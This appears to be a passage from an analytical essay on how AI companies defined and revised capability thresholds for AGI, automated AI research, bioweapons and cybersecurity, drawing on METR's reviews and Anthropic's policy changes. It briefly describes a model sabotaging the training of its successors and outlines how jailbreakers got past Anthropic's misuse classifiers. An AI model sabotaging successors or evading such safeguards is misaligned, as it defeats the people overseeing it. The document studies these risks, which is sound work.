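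Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI has a basis in the term's history, so it would be unfair to say that they simply lowered the bar. The researchers who adopted the term in the 2000s used "general" to distinguish their aim from programs built for one purpose. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, likewise separates breadth from performance, and it classed that year's chatbots as "emerging" AGI. On this view, the usual definition became more demanding when people began to use AGI to mean something superhuman.

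Other pioneers disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn from far less data, and better than people do. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, a measure on which the models of 2023 did badly. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI, had used Astra and found that it only did faster what he could do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that machines will pass, so he is not defending human uniqueness, and neither is Bach.

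In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation to a long drive, where disagreement about the destination grows as the travellers get close. Two people leaving Edinburgh can agree that they are going to London without settling on a street. When they reach the outskirts and have to choose one, they may discover that they had different streets in mind all along.

The history of the clause fits this comparison well. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft could sign a one-line definition because every plausible meaning of AGI lay far ahead in roughly the same direction. By 2025 the differences between those meanings were worth billions of dollars. Brockman similarly says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".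 The comparison fits distance less well, because two London streets are minutes apart, while Agüera y Arcas's definition and the $100 billion test could be many years apart.

### Whether any safeguard came late

Neither the clause nor its removal is known to have delayed any safety measure. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing because the model might reach a cybersecurity threshold. That decision did not require a view on AGI.

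The profit test could have caused a delay if it had lasted. If Brockman is right, Astra met the charter's definition in September 2026. But when the test was reported, OpenAI was forecasting its first annual profit for 2029. Unless a panel or a court had accepted a projection of future earnings, Microsoft might have kept its rights to AGI for years after a machine met the original definition. The redefinition would then have delayed an arrangement with a plausible safety purpose. OpenAI gave up that arrangement in October 2025, before it had declared AGI.

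The charter's promise to stop competing is the more serious candidate, because keeping it might have slowed a race. If Astra was AGI, then AGI was at most two years away from September 2024 onward. Several companies were building comparable models during that time, so a rival may well have had a better-than-even chance of building it in that time. OpenAI did not stop competing with any of them. It could reasonably have argued that no rival was ahead, or that none was safety-conscious enough. The charter's definition of AGI stayed the same throughout, so redefinition is a poor explanation for OpenAI's inaction. Commercial competition is a more likely one, helped by the fact that only OpenAI could decide whether the promise applied.

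## Company thresholds for AI that automates AI research

OpenAI's promise to stop competing depended on a forecast that OpenAI would make. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to write a commitment that was easier to check. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined two levels of ability at automating AI research and attached safeguards to each. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but admitted that this was getting hard to establish. Fourteen days later, it published a new policy that left out the lower level. Unlike most of the changed definitions described so far, this one had safety measures attached to it.

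### Why automated research matters for control

In I. J. Good's account, an intelligence explosion starts with a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, but a machine that was good only at AI research might be enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research, the extra work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The important question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if the company gets no more computing power. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years' worth of progress within months.

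AI that sped up AI research would leave people much less time to find out whether a new model behaves as they intended. Suppose a company needs six months to study a model properly and trains a new generation every twelve months. If automation cuts that interval to three months, the company will have trained two more generations by the time the study ends.

A model that does AI research also has access to its successors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a risk that Anthropic now calls high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates the training or deployment of later models. People who relied on those later models to check the earlier one might then learn nothing useful.

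### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3 combines filters against misuse with protection against theft of the model's files. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 because of worries about chemical and biological weapons. The clauses on AI research changed as follows.

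| Policy | What a model would have to do | What Anthropic would then owe |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Either fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Stronger security, possibly ASL-4 or higher, and further safety assurances |
| March 2025, lower level | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" |
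| March 2025, upper level | Dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
| February 2026, version 3.0 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Work towards the relevant goals in a non-binding roadmap |

An affirmative case is a document that identifies the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. Effective scaling means growth in training compute, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic was already using the phrase about two years in one as its working interpretation of the upper level, so version 3.0 kept that test almost unchanged.

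Williams and Freund report that Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case at the research threshold, and instead recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Security strong enough to stop theft by states, which the old policy called ASL-4, also became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

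The remaining threshold has changed since then. In the April entry of its public revision log, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers had found the phrase about two years of progress ambiguous. It could have meant a doubling in the rate at which AI improves or in how much researchers get done. Version 3.1 specifies the first. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy, but doubling the rate of improvement is much harder than doubling researchers' output, because their work is only one of the things that make models improve.

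The version that took effect in July 2026 also changed the baseline. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must now observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. If that fastest rate was a quarter above the 2018–2024 average, progress would have to reach 2.5 times the average to qualify, rather than twice the average as before. The words "or expect" make the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic can declare it met before measuring a doubling.

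### Sixteen employees and the entry-level researcher

By the time Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its models had saturated most of its tests for the lower level, so the tests could no longer settle whether a model had reached it. Anthropic said so at the launch and promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, which it did for Opus 4.6. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but conceded that this judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

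The ruling rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which METR examined in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people chose "unlikely". Anthropic then messaged the other five directly, and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant thought Opus 4.6 had reached the level.

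That was slightly wrong, since one of the five had never directly answered the question. A more serious flaw was that "unlikely" meant any chance below 50 per cent. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. METR also criticised the survey's framing. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and the table containing the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR found no sign that the messages had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the messages.

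METR doubted that employees could judge the effect of AI on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. A similar bias would lead staff to overrate a model, while the follow-up messages could only have led them to underrate it, so the survey's errors may have partly cancelled out.

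According to the summary that accompanied its original review, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests showed that Opus 4.6 was incapable of such research, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field.

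METR also thought that Anthropic had asked about the wrong ability. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even though no human job was fully automated in the survey's sense. This is a good argument for measuring acceleration directly, as version 3.0 does, though METR made it to criticise the risk report, not to defend the new policy.

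### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it was harder than it had expected in 2023 to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but nobody could show that they had passed them, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action. The US government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

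Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, consider the main justification to be a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and its rivals didn't, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic says it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Version 3.0's most controversial change was to remove Anthropic's promise not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. That promise implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which it could already do.

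Anthropic's promise had been weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version included an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2025, that was a fairly ordinary situation for an AI company.

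Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post. Williams and Freund report that he said the policy's biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause. He also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". His argument is strongest on security, because promising security that a company can't achieve protects nobody. It is weaker on pausing, because any company can pause if it accepts the consequences.

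Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to support most of it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more. The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers unreleased models posing significant extra risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he had doubted that such reports would be useful but changed his mind after reading the second. He found that it contained a good deal of alarming information that the company had not been obliged to disclose.

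Critics complain that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Williams and Freund also object that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release will cause less of a stir than a pause would have. They warn that companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now copy its retreat. They argue that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for it. They also object that the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

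The three checks used for chess and the Turing test give a mixed result here. Anthropic wrote both versions and had presented the lower level as a sufficient reason to act. It also had reasons for the change that were unrelated to any machine's success, but they explain the change to the upper level better than the change to the lower one. Rivals and hostile states affect whether a company can implement ASL-4 security much more than whether it can write a document about its own model's risks, and Anthropic was already writing something similar for Opus 4.6. The announcement doesn't mention the entry-level researcher. The most likely explanation for dropping that level is the one Anthropic had given two weeks earlier, that it could no longer confidently rule the level out. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was about to reach it.

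This still differs from the AI effect, because Anthropic never suggested that replacing a junior researcher had turned out to be trivial, or that a model able to do it would be safe.

### The reward for not declaring

Williams and Freund report another justification for version 3.0. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold reached could oblige Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or to pause. Anthropic also decided whether a threshold had been reached, so it had a reason to find that one had not, which could mislead the public about the risk.

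This can happen without anyone lying. The evidence was a survey in which one answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent, and someone had to decide what to ask, whom to ask again and how to report the one person who never answered. METR found faults in all three decisions, and each fault made the model look less capable or the result look tidier. Either the incentive or haste would produce this pattern.

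Anthropic's remedy was to reduce the consequences of declaring that it has reached a threshold. The company loses little by doing so if it then only has to do further work towards goals it has already published. Cotra reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic stated, in the disclosure document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is consistent with Anthropic having less to lose from a declaration, but securities law also punishes companies that hide risks from investors, and some investors may have regarded faster research as good news.

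If declaring that a threshold has been crossed requires less of a company, the company has less reason to avoid declaring it, so the public gets better information but less protection. The alternative would be to keep the more demanding safeguard and let someone outside the company decide when it is required. Anthropic argued in February that no well-established organisations existed to review its reports more broadly, but by the summer it had given METR access.

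### Whether Anthropic passed the threshold in 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating than before, because Anthropic's best task-based tests were now saturated.

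Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the company's report was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two and more likely too high than too low. The company added in that version, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa also reports that METR used the private version's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

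In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The review accompanied a larger study. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures, which compare Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

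| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that changing an assumption about the spread of task difficulty is enough to produce the wider range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range and the same lower figure for all developers. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace on open-ended work could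 differ.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the later pace would look faster than it was. AI may also have been helping a little then, which would have the opposite effect.

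Whether Anthropic has met its own threshold depends on how one reads the clause about the cause. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). If the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace, Anthropic was still some way short. But the July wording, as Cotra describes it, seems to require only that the pace has doubled and that AI is a plausible explanation, which a figure of about two would satisfy. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

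The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold that depends on that difference will remain in dispute even if everyone is honest. The resulting delay comes from uncertain measurement, and Anthropic's attempt to make the threshold clearer did not remove it.

### What METR could not publish

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had most influenced METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

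The reason makes some sense, because if research methods that speed up AI are dangerous, publishing them would spread the danger. But a company that merely wanted to keep commercial secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive prevailed. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged both considerations and agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the research, though by how much was "hard to say exactly".

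METR's work also had limits. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for the work free of charge. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

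Even so, the visit revealed something outsiders could not have worked out for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. The public therefore can't use product launches to check a threshold that depends on a company's internal pace.

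Specialists took the result seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Before METR's report, the most bullish of Lifland's group had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Afterwards the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. People who had discounted each new ability as it appeared would have reacted less.

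### What a doubling requires

Cotra's calculation shows why it mattered which kind of doubling Anthropic chose in April. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double the total to four, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.

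Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

√(labour × experimental computing).

With computing fixed, doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement between the two numbers may be a coincidence. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing are equally important. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, doubling the rate would take only about 2.8 times the labour,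 and tripling it about 5.2 times.

In the same model, if AI only doubles what researchers get done, methods improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and total progress rises from 2 units to about 2.4. A threshold defined by researchers' productivity would therefore be met when AI was improving only about 20 per cent faster than before. Readers who interpreted version 3.0 this way would have expected a declaration much earlier than readers who interpreted it the other way.

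It is unclear where the older entry-level threshold falls on this scale. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. A junior researcher's job is less demanding than that, so some model may have passed the old lower level in 2026. But the word "fully" meant that a model had to do every part of a junior's job, and Anthropic may have doubled its pace before any model could. If so, dropping the lower level would not have delayed anything.

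### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon after Anthropic's first one, and both later revised how they covered AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 included it under model autonomy. The April 2025 revision made "AI self-improvement" a separate category with two levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI would then have to meet a stricter security standard. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

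Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 described two levels of capability. A model at the lower level could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, and one at the upper level could automate the whole process cheaply. In February 2025 the company redefined the lower level as the ability to substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, and the upper level as the ability to replace any team at Google working on improving AI, at a similar cost. It recommended security levels for both and directed these recommendations at the whole field, much as Anthropic did with its stricter safeguards a year later.

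| Company and policy | Acceleration that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2 times | 2018–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025, lower level | About 2 times | 2020–2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical level | 5 times | 2024 |

So the same event could require one company to act and leave another free to continue. A laboratory that had doubled its pace would reach Google DeepMind's lower level but be less than halfway to OpenAI's Critical level. It might well have passed OpenAI's High level, but that depends on how one compares a model with a very good engineer, and Anthropic's survey was a poor way to make that sort of judgement.

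In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 had not reached its High level for self-improvement. In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either of the company's levels for AI research. Both findings came before the acceleration that METR described at Anthropic, and they are poor evidence of whether either company's models have reached those levels by the end of 2026. METR's eleven-week study covered only Anthropic, so its estimate can't be applied to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

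### What a delay costs

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 109 days (about 3.6 months) since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure. At that rate of doubling, a delay of *t* months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6).

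| Delay | Doublings | Tasks become longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 87 days, from Anthropic's ruling on Opus 4.6 to METR's published review | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 113 days, from the end of the August report's period to METR's review | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

If a safeguard comes a year late, models would therefore be able to do tasks about ten times as long as those it was designed for, such as a week of work alone instead of half a day. A check that depends on a person reading through what the model did becomes much harder when there is ten times as much to read. Danger doesn't increase in exact proportion to task length, though, and many tasks that matter for safety don't involve software.

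Outside review is also slow enough to have this problem. METR's review of the evidence on Opus 4.6 appeared in May and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had. At this rate, time horizons would have roughly doubled by the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold.

The estimated rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January METR introduced a larger set of tasks, which lowered the scores of some old models and raised those of recent ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At the new rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about 17 times as long during a year's delay, compared with 10 times at the old rate. METR had changed its standard after machines did well on the old one, as critics accuse sceptics of doing, and the change made progress look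 faster.

Uncertainty about a single model can matter as much as any of this. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. Its top is more than twelve times its bottom, which is about thirteen months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic had to judge this same model against its entry-level researcher threshold.

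## Biology and cybersecurity thresholds that were declared reached

Companies sometimes apply safeguards before they are sure a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards for its biological weapons threshold to its newest model, although it could not tell whether the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later. In September 2026, OpenAI went further and declared that a model had reached the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. These cases count against the hypothesis of systematic delay. One likely reason for the difference is that both companies had written down what to do when they were unsure.

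### What a model must be able to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes capability thresholds in terms of what an AI system might help someone do or might do on its own, and other companies describe theirs similarly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of several developers. Some of these thresholds appear below, along with two for weapons.

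| Company and subject | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy them |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal |
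| Amazon, cybersecurity | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Meta, cybersecurity | Break into a company's fully updated network from start to finish |
| Magic, cybersecurity | Cut a malicious expert's cost of finding unknown flaws to a tenth or less |

Applying these thresholds does not require deciding whether a model understands biology or software. The AI effect could still change how people interpret words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", because someone used to capable models may be less impressed by the same amount of help.

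### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, did not need the ASL-3 safeguards, but warned that its next models might. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, so it applied them and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

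Anthropic ran ten kinds of biological evaluation on the Claude 4 models, including a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on this test within a year, even though the experts answered questions only in their own specialities.

In another evaluation, closer to the danger Anthropic had in mind, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical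 mistakes.

Other results were less alarming. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, but that both new models made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Opus 4 also could not reliably complete short tasks in computational biology. Because the groups were so small and produced only written plans, the evidence was too weak to show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it was a good reason to doubt that the model was safe without extra protection.

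Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the safeguards that followed. Separate models called classifiers screen questions and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones. Slower, more powerful classifiers look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who found a jailbreak that worked across the whole subject. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. A model's files are so large that copying them at the restricted speed would take a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice a theft.

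In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, and they needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Anthropic acknowledges that the version it deployed might be easier to defeat, because it uses smaller classifiers and aims for fewer false alarms. The challenge is good evidence that classifiers make misuse slower and harder, but a determined group could spend 50 hours on it.

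Anthropic was more cautious about the threshold than about what the safeguards had to achieve. Its policy required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, which it interpreted as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that a stricter reading would also cover unlikely paths, but argued that the benefit would not justify the burden.

### OpenAI's precaution two months later

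OpenAI also took precautions before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards and wider testing because its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice as much as the threshold describes.

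OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. For a model at the High level, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security during development. For ChatGPT agent, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used classifiers and monitors that ran continuously.

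Neither company declared that a model had definitely reached the threshold, so there is no declaration date to use in measuring delay. The safeguards were operating anyway, and both companies could afford them. Anthropic later said it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and its classifiers block only a narrow class of requests that few customers make. Precaution would have been much harder if it had meant stopping work on the model, which may help explain why Anthropic was less willing to make binding commitments about automated research.

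### The zone of ambiguity

A model that fails a biology test probably can't guide a novice through the work, so failure is strong evidence of low risk. Passing is weaker evidence of high risk, because a novice also needs materials, time and practical skill. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, or a strong one that it was high. This was its main example of the "zone of ambiguity".

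Laboratory experiments could settle more. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many thought. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger study. In February 2026, it said that the results of an extensive laboratory trial were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

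The largest trial of this kind to be made public appeared six days before that statement. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

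| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. It shows no benefit from AI, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could have hidden a large effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

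Other measures suggest a modest benefit from AI. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

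The trial also shows why a model with a high test score may not help much in a laboratory. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often named the wrong genetic sequences and materials for copying DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

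The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial was inconclusive about the models of mid-2025 and could provide even less evidence about those of 2026.

After models beat experts on a virology test, people decided that the test didn't prove much and asked for a laboratory trial. This resembles the AI effect, but Anthropic had tried a laboratory experiment in 2024, before it activated ASL-3, and making a weapon obviously requires practical skill. More importantly, Anthropic kept its safeguards on while it asked for stronger evidence before concluding that the risk was high, so the higher standard of proof did not delay its own protections.

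Uncertain measurement may have delayed safety measures by governments and competitors, since uncertain findings gave them a weak case for acting. A company's policy of acting when in doubt protects only its own customers and models.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI eventually made a firm finding about cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Six months later it began to suspect that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached Critical, the next level up. OpenAI had rewritten its definition of Critical since the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as the table shows. A *zero-day exploit* attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

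| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way to reach Critical | Develop zero-day exploits "across all software projects" without human intervention | Develop them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention |
| Second way to reach Critical | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a goal | The same |
| Condition for further development | Risk no higher than High once safeguards are in place | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security good enough for the Critical level |
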